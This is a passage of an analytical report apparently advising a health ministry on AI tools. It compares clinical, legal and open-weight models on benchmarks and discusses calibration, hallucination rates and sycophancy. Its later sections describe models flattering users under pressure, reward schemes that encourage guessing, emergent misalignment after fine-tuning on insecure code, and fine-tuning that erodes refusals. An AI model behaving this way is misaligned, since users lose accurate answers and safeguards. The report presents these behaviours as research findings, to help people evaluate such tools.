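| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

GPT-5.5 may have come last partly because doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and it wrote the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. OpenEvidence ran the survey, which is a more serious concern, and only 1.2 per cent of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed the survey. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin. Doctors spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, too little to check many claims against the literature.

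The studies disagree even on questions from HealthBench, which both used. In the first, a panel of AI models marked the answers, and OpenEvidence trailed GPT by 25 points. In the second, doctors compared pairs of answers, and OpenEvidence had an accuracy margin of 14 points. The use of AI judges doesn't fully explain the difference, because AI models also generally preferred OpenEvidence when Feng and colleagues gave them the same pairs from the main set. The source of the real queries may matter more. According to Feng and colleagues, Oermann's team took its real queries from an institution's ChatGPT service. Doctors probably send different questions to different tools, and in each study the kind of tool that had originally received the questions won.

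### A test of harmful advice

For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from written requests for advice that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, so the questions came from neither side. They made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the answer. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far its benefit exceeded its harm. A system loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one, and loses more if the possible harm is severe.

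The July 2026 version tests 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search reference sources before answering. AMBOSS (2026) identifies the tools as OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and its own LiSA. As a group, they beat the four best general models. The systems made potentially severe errors in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than four fifths of the severe errors were omissions. Telling the general models to be complete improved their scores, but the same instruction made the clinical tools worse, probably because their makers had already given them suitable instructions. Some of the clinical tools' advantage therefore comes from a prompt that any builder could write, but they stayed ahead with or without the added instruction.

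In the first edition, from December 2025, the lead was narrower. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists LiSA at 62.3 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9, Glass Health at 59.0 and GPT-5 at 58.3. Clinical tools have stayed at the top through more than half a year of rapid progress in general models. Doximity, a vendor, says its own tool also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Because vendors could update their tools during those months, the results do not show that any fixed model kept its lead.

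Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases each. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the assisted doctors scored below frontier models working alone. These doctors exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the assistant and often left out its good suggestions. When a tool leaves the decision to a person, whether that person uses its advice may matter as much as a few points of difference between base models.

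### Specialized products on general models

A clinical product may run on a general language model accessed through an API and owe its success to its library, instructions and scaffold. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, describes Doctorina, a system for patients, as a clinical scaffold around language models. Strong results from such a product are evidence for specialized tools, but not against building them on frontier APIs.

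Scaffolds vary widely in what they add. The Doctorina paper cites one evaluation where clinical agents were modestly more accurate than the models they ran on, but used over ten times as much text and in some settings took more than twice as long. Prompting alone can also replace some training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that shows a general model similar solved examples, lets it reason in writing and combines several answers. With Medprompt, the model matched or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard tests.

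Models with specialized weights have a mixed record. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7 per cent on management plans and 87.7 on linked series of questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 reached about 96. The health ministry's decision on whether to order vaccine is more like writing a management plan than assigning a diagnosis code.

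Some reported leads are out of date by the time they are published, and slow publication can make them look much longer than they were. In *GastroGPT*, expert raters gave a specialized gastroenterology model an average of 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. The study appeared in August 2025, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5 and well over a year after Google retired the Bard name.

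### Legal research

In the best recent test of legal research, specialized tools and a general model scored almost the same. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave 200 questions about American law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* describes the design, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other. The legal products were ahead of ChatGPT, "but only just", according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. If the scores were near 80 per cent, for illustration, the margin of error on 200 right-or-wrong questions would be about five points either way, so a four-point spread is weak evidence of any ranking.

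The biggest legal research companies are missing from the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. A vendor that did badly has more reason to withhold its scores than one that did well, so the published average may overstate how well legal products perform. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on policy or business decisions, which are closer to the ministry's problem.

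### Tasks where a tiny model wins

Small fine-tuned models do best when the task is to sort text into fixed categories. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model that sorts patients' online requests according to a hospital's own rules. After fine-tuning on the hospital's data, MacBERT, with 0.1 billion parameters, sorted requests better than the medical model HuatuoGPT-II and the general model Qwen2.5-7B, which is seventy times MacBERT's size. Neither of the larger models had been trained on that data.

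That asymmetry explains most of the gap. The hospital has its own administrative convention for which words make a request count as a prescription refill, and that convention cannot be inferred from how the drug works. The larger models also sometimes produced categories that were not on the list, whereas a classifier like MacBERT can only output the categories it was trained on. The comparison included no frontier model, and a prompt with clear definitions and some examples might have narrowed the gap. Still, a newer general model will need to be given the hospital's conventions.

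Medical images are another good case for small models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical image tasks, and that its 4-billion-parameter version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive rival. The ministry could use a similar small classifier to sort incoming outbreak reports by its own alert levels, though drawing conclusions from those reports is a different kind of task.

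### How far open-weight models trail

A builder who fine-tunes an open-weight model starts from a base that is already some months behind the best models. Epoch AI estimates the delay with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average delay was four months, up from three in an earlier analysis that covered 2023 to October 2025. If the open-weight model must score strictly higher, the delay is six months.

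How far an open-weight model lags depends heavily on how lag is defined. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By those scores, it was five to eight months behind.

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates a delay of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar range, putting DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the June model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came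 out six months earlier.

The delay also varies from month to month and task to task. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a general text leaderboard. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the delay in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a delay of four to seven months there, down from six to ten for earlier models.

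A reasonable estimate is that the largest open-weight models, which need a server, trail frontier models by four to eight months. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach frontier performance within a year. A ministry that wants a model to run on a laptop therefore faces an additional lag because the model must be smaller.

### A tool retrained once a year

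Suppose the base is L months behind the frontier when the builder chooses it, training and testing take d months, and the builder replaces the model every T months. Averaged over its working life, the model inside the tool is then

L + d + T/2

months behind the frontier, before counting any benefit from specialization. The table assumes one month of training or testing.

| Base and schedule | Months behind at launch | On average | Just before replacement |
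|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier API, new model once a year | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Open-weight, 4 months behind, retrained once a year | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Open-weight, 8 months behind, retrained once a year | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| Open-weight, 4 months behind, retrained every 3 months | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |

If open-weight models lag the frontier by four months, updating once a year adds more delay than choosing open weights. A builder who retrains every three months stays slightly closer to the frontier than an API customer who changes models once a year, but API customers can change models much more often.

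Specialization offsets some of this delay. If the training is worth s months of frontier progress on the task, the tool leads the newest frontier model for

s − L − d

months after launch, or not at all if the result is negative. AlphaBet's forecasting training, which brought GLM-4.5-Air (July 2025) level with GLM-5 (February 2026), suggests a rough value of seven months for s. With a lag of four months and a month of training, such a tool would lead for two months and trail for the remaining ten. With a lag of six months or more, it would never lead.

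The value of s depends heavily on the task. In the first edition of the test by Wu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.2 per cent, barely above the 58.1 per cent of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from the first half of 2025. General progress on that kind of medical advice was slow, so general models could have needed many months to close LiSA's lead of a few points. On the hospital's sorting task, s may have no clear limit, because general progress does not give a model the hospital's rules.

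### Repeating the fine-tune

Defenders of specialized models can reply that a builder can keep a fine-tuned model current by repeating the fine-tuning on each better open-weight base. This is an advantage over BloombergGPT, whose developer would have had to train a whole new model. Reusing earlier work also shortens d. Fine-tuning need not greatly weaken the base's other abilities, since MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than ordinary Gemma models of the same size.

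But repetition only stops the tool from falling further behind. At each launch it is again L + d − s months behind the frontier, and it gets closer only if one of those numbers improves. If general developers add similar tasks to their own training, s may shrink, making each repetition less useful. A rival using an API can also reuse its work by moving its library, instructions and tests to the next frontier model. The plan relies on a few companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. If they stopped, L would grow by a month every month.

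A ministry that needs the best available advice should expect a yearly fine-tune to fall short for most of the year, except on narrow tasks or where general models improve slowly. The lag behind newer general models matters less if the tool only has to improve on an analyst's unaided work. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so if GPT-5 was good enough for the analyst's summaries in autumn 2025, an open-weight base probably was by the following spring.

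## Calibration and guessing in smaller open-weight models

Suppose the ministry's analyst asks how many people took part in a 2009 trial of a bird flu vaccine, and her tool has not retrieved the paper. The model's weights may contain the number. If they do not, the model can report that it lacks the number or make up a plausible one. If it gives a figure, it can also give a probability that the figure is correct. These answers draw on three abilities: recalling facts, recognizing which facts are missing, and giving probabilities that match how often its answers are correct. A small model is at a disadvantage in the first because its weights can hold fewer facts. The other two depend much more on how developers train the model.

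### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) that several of the forecasting studies reported, researchers sort a model's forecasts into groups by stated probability and weight each group's gap by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in group b, N is the total number of forecasts, conf(b) is the group's average stated probability, and acc(b) is the share of its forecasts that came true. The table gives a worked example with 100 invented forecasts.

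| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Gap | Contribution to the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 (10%) | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| 40% | 30 | 9 (30%) | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.09. But 31 of the 100 events happened, so a forecaster who answered 31 per cent every time would have an ECE of zero and would be no help to anyone. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They draw one of each at random and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence. This ranking score, known as AUROC, is 0.5 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect separation.

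Small tests also inflate the ECE. With 265 questions in ten equal groups, each group has only about 26, so chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of roughly 0.07.

### How often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

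wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not answered)

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for the revised test. The firm reported the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

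| Model | Weights | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 50% |
| Command A+ | Open | 14% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 4% |

MiniCPM5-1B, an open-weight model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the older set of questions, at 1 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page of September 2026.

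Size explains little of this spread. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models knew more but did not consistently guess less. In their 2025 results, Llama 3.1 405B guessed relatively little, while gpt-oss-120b guessed a lot. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano had a better balance of right and wrong answers than some larger models. Changes between versions also suggest that training matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, although accuracy rose only modestly. OpenAI does not disclose the models' sizes, so an increase in size may have contributed, but given the small gain in accuracy, extra knowledge probably did not cause most of the drop.

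A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. The firm also publishes a net score, the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Combining it with the hallucination rate shows that, per 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. About a fifth of the answers Opus gives are therefore wrong, compared with a fourteenth of Carbon's. In the 2025 test Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small closed model, had a fairly low hallucination rate of 26 per cent, but it answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly and about 22 per cent wrongly. A model that refused every question would have had a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in that test.

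If a tool can search a library, a small model that admits ignorance may be a better base than a larger one that guesses, because the admission can trigger a search. Jackson and colleagues recommend such models for this purpose, but point out that searching well takes some knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test, gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means the Model Context Protocol, and so searches for the wrong thing. A small model could make the same mistake with the abbreviations in a vaccine trial.

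### Why right-or-wrong rewards cause overconfidence

Developers train most reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. A right answer scores 1, and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so training favours guessing. Most benchmarks use the same scoring, and Jackson and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others that this is a main reason models still make things up.

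The rule also distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose the evidence supports answer A with 60 per cent probability and answer B with 40, and the model at first gives A in 60 per cent of its attempts and B in the rest. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always giving A would raise the average to 0.60, so training pushes the probability that the model assigns to the words of answer A towards 100 per cent, although A is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Any confidence that the model states in writing has no effect on the reward, so nothing in the rule keeps that stated confidence accurate.

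When Chandak and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for accuracy alone, it answered more questions correctly, but its Brier score became worse than if it had given every answer zero confidence. Standard GRPO can cause a separate problem, exaggerated confidence, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

It may also help explain why Llama 3.1 405B guessed so little, since Meta released the model in July 2024, before reasoning models trained this way became common. However, one model is weak evidence, and Gemini 4 Argon shows that a developer can now build a strong reasoning model that rarely guesses.

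### Penalties, proper scores and recalibration

A developer can discourage guessing by making wrong answers cost something. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs k and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > k ÷ (1 + k)

The net score in AA-Omniscience uses k = 1, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. The ministry might want a model to be 90 per cent sure before it states the number of people in a vaccine trial, which means k = 9. But training with k = 9 builds that threshold into the model, and another user might want a different one.

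A proper score such as the Brier score avoids this, because the model learns to output a confidence level and the scaffold can apply whatever threshold the user prefers. Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer with a stated probability below 0.1 by "I do not know". Their Brier-only reward produced frequent "Unknown" answers, which were a fault in a forecaster but would be reasonable in a reference tool. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar methods for mathematics and other reasoning tasks. RLCR adds a Brier term to the right-or-wrong reward. DCPO trains the reasoning text and the stated confidence separately, because improving accuracy and improving calibration can require opposite changes to the weights.

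*Do Your Own Research* tests such a reward on a larger scale, with a model that does its own searching. Training reduced the ECE of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 0.185 to 0.128, the lowest in a comparison that included four frontier models. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.07 on a test this small, so the training may have removed about half of the real calibration error. ECE also fell in two other versions of the experiment, from 0.099 to 0.065 when the model could see the market price and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it could not search. This consistency makes the calibration result more convincing than the model's 0.002 lead over Claude Opus 4.5 in Brier score.

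The trained model is still not well calibrated without the market price. It scored 0.254, and a calibrated forecaster cannot average worse than 0.25 on yes-or-no questions in the long run. The before-and-after comparison is also imperfect, because the ECE covers only the questions on which a model submitted a forecast. The untrained model submitted forecasts for 79 per cent of the questions and the trained model for nearly all of them. The reward encouraged submitting a forecast, since submitting nothing earned 0.55 and answering 50 per cent earned 0.75. That is sensible for yes-or-no questions, because a forecast of 50 per cent already represents having no information either way.

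Recalibration needs no further training. The developer collects questions with known answers, checks how often the model was right at each level of confidence, and adjusts its later confidence levels to match. Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to forecast. It was right 70 per cent of the time when it stated 93 per cent confidence, and 44 per cent of the time when it stated 75 per cent. A scaffold could replace 93 with 70 and 75 with 44. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as the stated confidence rises. It cannot reverse the order of two answers, so if the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, recalibration will not fix that.

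The correction uses only the model's written output, so it works equally well with a frontier API. But if the vendor changes the model, the ministry has to collect the data again.

### Calibration on other tasks

Training Qwen3-8B to forecast also improved its calibration on questions unrelated to forecasting. Chandak and colleagues tested the trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, without retrieval on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), and it was better calibrated than the original on all three. According to an early abstract, the training also reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA. This is a good sign for a ministry that wants one small model for several jobs.

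All three tests have short answers that are either right or wrong, like most of the training questions. A summary of vaccine trials contains dozens of claims, many of them partly right. A model that is well calibrated on names and dates may still be overconfident about how strong the evidence is.

The benefit was uneven even among forecasts. Chandak and colleagues checked whether the model's probabilities for events up to 2028 were logically consistent, by measuring how much a trader could gain from their contradictions. Overall, the contradictions fell by 15 per cent. But they rose by 46 per cent between a question and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. The analyst could get incompatible probabilities by asking whether the strain will spread between people and then whether it will fail to.

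Calibration can also worsen when questions come from a different news source. Eternis-Forecaster 8B had an ECE of 0.093 on its main test and 0.089 on sports questions, but 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera. Its ranking score on the Al Jazeera questions fell to 0.587, not much better than chance. A ministry should check calibration on the kinds of questions it plans to ask before relying on the stated probabilities.

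### Reading confidence from inside the model

Someone who holds a model's weights can see its internal activity, which is the list of numbers that each layer produces for every token. They can also see the probability the model then calculates for each possible next token. A frontier API returns text and in some cases token probabilities, but not the internal activity.

Sarfati and colleagues at Eternis and the interpretability company Goodfire used this activity to estimate confidence. They had models answer thousands of forecasting questions with known outcomes, recorded the activity, and trained a small classifier called a probe to predict from it whether each answer was right. They did not change the models' weights. The table compares the probes with the probabilities the models stated in writing.

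| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Ranking score, stated | Ranking score, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | about 0.76 | about 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The large improvements in ECE are not by themselves a reason to choose open weights. The probes were trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated probabilities were uncorrected. Recalibrating the stated probabilities with the same data might have achieved much of the improvement, and an API customer could do that too. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues compared recalibrated stated probabilities with a probe. For a model trained with DCPO, the recalibrated probabilities had an ECE of 0.125 and the probe had an ECE of 0.143.

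The ranking scores are better evidence for the value of access to the weights, because recalibration cannot improve them much. Eternis-Forecaster, which already had forecasting training, gained nothing from the probe. GLM-4.5-Air gained 0.110 after the team removed answers whose reasoning had already revealed a probability. GLM-4.7-Flash's gain in a similar check could have been due to chance. For Qwen3-8B in the mathematics experiment, the probe's ranking score was 0.894 before DCPO training and 0.929 after it, compared with 0.752 and 0.865 for token probabilities. A probe therefore seems most useful for a model that has not learned to state its confidence well.

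Internal activity can also reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. In 78.5 per cent of those 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. The probe is too unreliable to check a single forecast, but it could help to choose which forecasts a person should examine.

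A builder with the weights can also make the model answer before it reasons. When the team did this with a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster, the immediate answer matched the usual one on 67 per cent of the test questions, and the stated confidence was nearly the same. Accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher when the model reasoned first. The team also used the token probabilities from a single pass to measure how widely the model's probability was spread over different answers. Using that spread to decide which questions needed full reasoning cut the generated text by 30 to 47 per cent without reducing accuracy.

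A ministry could spend that saving on more searches. The 8B forecaster was right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they did not.

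## Sycophancy, slant and the side effects of fine-tuning

A well-calibrated forecast helps the ministry only if the tool keeps to it when a user objects without new evidence. Suppose the tool estimates a 10 per cent chance that the bird flu strain will spread between people within a year, and the evidence supports that figure. The analyst's director replies that he has worked on influenza for twenty years and is sure the risk is much higher, but he offers no new facts. If the tool then raises its estimate to 30 per cent, that is sycophancy, which means giving users the answer they want at the expense of accuracy.

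Politeness differs from sycophancy because the tool can acknowledge the director's worry and still answer 10 per cent. If he attaches a report of a nurse who caught the virus from a patient, the tool is justified in raising its figure. If the tool misreads the evidence and would give everyone the same wrong figure, that is plain error.

### Pressure and evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns these distinctions into two conditions. Let π(· | P, C, Q) be the model's distribution of answers to question Q, given context C and social pressure P. Pressure independence requires

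π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q)

so that insisting changes nothing. Evidence responsiveness requires the answers to change when the relevant context changes. The paper calls a model sycophantic if it breaks either condition. That stretches the word, since a tool that ignores the infected nurse is stubborn rather than flattering. But a test of resistance to pressure alone would give a perfect score to a tool that never changed its mind.

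The director's opinion is also some evidence, because experienced people are often right. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by asking for each probability with three versions of the prompt. The first mentions no opinion, the second says that a named third person believes the event will happen, and the third attributes the same belief to the user. Nothing suggests that the user knows more than the third person, so the paper counts any further shift in the third version as sycophancy. It measures this shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The table shows how each model's shift would change a forecast of 10 per cent.

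| Model | Extra shift towards the user | 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.163 | 26 per cent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.624 | 17 per cent |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 14 per cent |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.201 | 12 per cent |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 0.075 | 11 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 0.069 | 11 per cent |

Only one of the three tasks behind these figures, predicting how a conversation will end, is forecasting. The other two are moral and cultural judgements. Even so, the smallest models look like a poor choice for users with strong views.

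### Open-weight and frontier models under pressure

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) also tests sycophancy, by asking models to prove 501 false statements made by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. A model fails if it "proves" the statement without noticing the flaw. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad. When a model gave a steady verdict, the study asked again with the user stating the opposite preference, and counted reversals.

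Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test that uses requests for personal advice to measure, among other things, how often a model reassures people, softens criticism or accepts a doubtful premise. Klem and Peters (2026) ran a version of it on newer models in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They included pairs of prompts that describe the same quarrel from each side, so a model that finds both narrators blameless has contradicted itself.

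| Test | Closed models, rate of sycophancy | Open-weight models, rate of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| False statements to prove | GPT-5 28.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 33.1%, Grok 4 43.0%, o4-mini 46.3% | gpt-oss-120b 33.5%, Qwen3-4B 55.5%, Qwen3-235B 64.9%, DeepSeek-V3.1 70.1% |
| Reversal after a stated preference | Gemini models 11%, GPT models 12% | Gemma models 30%, Qwen models 35%, Mistral models 40% |
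| Personal advice, through the API | Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.4%, Gemini 3 Flash 47.1%, ChatGPT-5.3 63.6% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash 68.3% |

The closed models did better on average, but open weights are probably not the cause. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b did about as well as the closed Gemini 3 Pro. The open models that Jiang and colleagues tested were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and mostly older than the closed ones. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, reversed itself only 8.1 per cent of the time. Some reversals may also be reasonable, because whether a choice is good can depend on what the person wants. Models reversed themselves most often on education (39 per cent) and much less on health (13 per cent).

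Smaller models are more sycophantic on some tests but not on others. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that the smaller Qwen 3 models were more sycophantic on medical exam questions. In BrokenMath, however, Qwen3-4B was less sycophantic than a Qwen 3 model almost sixty times its size, and Cheng and colleagues found that size had no effect on sycophancy in personal advice.

Ability seems to help most when the model can work out the answer itself. On BrokenMath's proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8 per cent of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2 per cent when it could not. No model can work out next year's events with certainty, so a model used for forecasting may be closer to the case where GPT-5 could not solve the problem.

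Directors also tend to object more than once. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who presses for a favoured answer over five messages, in 390 scenarios. A second model judged whether any reply gave the user more than the evidence supported. Only 6 per cent of the failures it located were in the first reply, so tests with a single exchange miss most such failures.

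| Model | Weights | Failures, ordinary instructions | Failures, told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 26.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 27.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 42.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 49.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 55.1% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 59.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 64.4% | 7.4% |

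A paragraph of instructions on accuracy made far more difference to sycophancy than the choice of model, though it worked less well on GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 than on the others. DeepSeek's rates may look too high because Pulipaka and colleagues favoured scenarios that this model had failed. The accuracy instructions also made several models' replies colder. In a separate set of 110 scenarios, the share in which Gemini failed to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A ministry can probably tolerate brusque replies from a forecasting tool, and a more balanced prompt avoided most of this effect while still cutting sycophancy by half or more.

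With any base model, the scaffold can also apply pressure independence directly. It can send the director's new evidence to the model in a fresh conversation, leave out his opinion, and show him the resulting forecast beside the one it gave during the argument.

Users can also put pressure on literature tools by citing references. SycEval, an earlier test, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. *PARROT* (2025) reports that models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases, mostly from wrong to right. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) notes that rebuttals with citations were the most effective. A real citation may justify a new answer, so a literature tool should look up the paper before changing its summary.

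### What fine-tuning can damage

A builder usually starts from a model that already follows instructions, and that model is already sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models with published training recipes after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. The next stage, which trains the model towards answers that people or other models prefer, raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, though many researchers blame that stage for sycophancy.

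The last stage of OLMo 3's training used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, much as forecast training does. This stage raised the rate at which the model agreed with users' stated opinions from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. The same kind of training raised Tülu 3's rate by only 1.5 points, and neither model changed by more than about four points on the other two tests. One large increase in six comparisons does not show that such training generally causes sycophancy, but it does mean that a forecasting team should test for it, even though the training reward depends only on outcomes.

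Training for warmth does clearer harm. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on answers that had been rewritten in a caring, personal tone under an instruction to preserve all factual details. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they more often confirmed users' false beliefs. Models trained to be cold did not deteriorate in this way, so the warm tone seems to be the cause, rather than fine-tuning in general.

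Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported similar behaviour in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, including one with only half a billion parameters.

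Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), and found that refusals weakened somewhat even when the training examples were harmless.

These risks apply unevenly to reasoning-support tools:

- **Warmth.** Forecasts and citations do not call for it. The risk arises if a vendor later trains the tool to sound friendlier.
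- **Sycophancy.** Forecast training rewards accuracy and not agreement, but its questions normally include no user who argues, so it does not teach resistance either. Training on preferred reports, as with AstaBrief, carries more risk. Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred answers in existing datasets were more reassuring and less direct than the rejected ones.
- **Broad misbehaviour.** Honest forecasts scored against real outcomes are very different from concealed security flaws. A literature dataset full of wrong medical claims would be more worrying.
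- **Lost refusals.** This is the likeliest problem, since harmless data can cause it. It matters for a bird flu literature tool, which someone could ask how to make the virus spread more easily.

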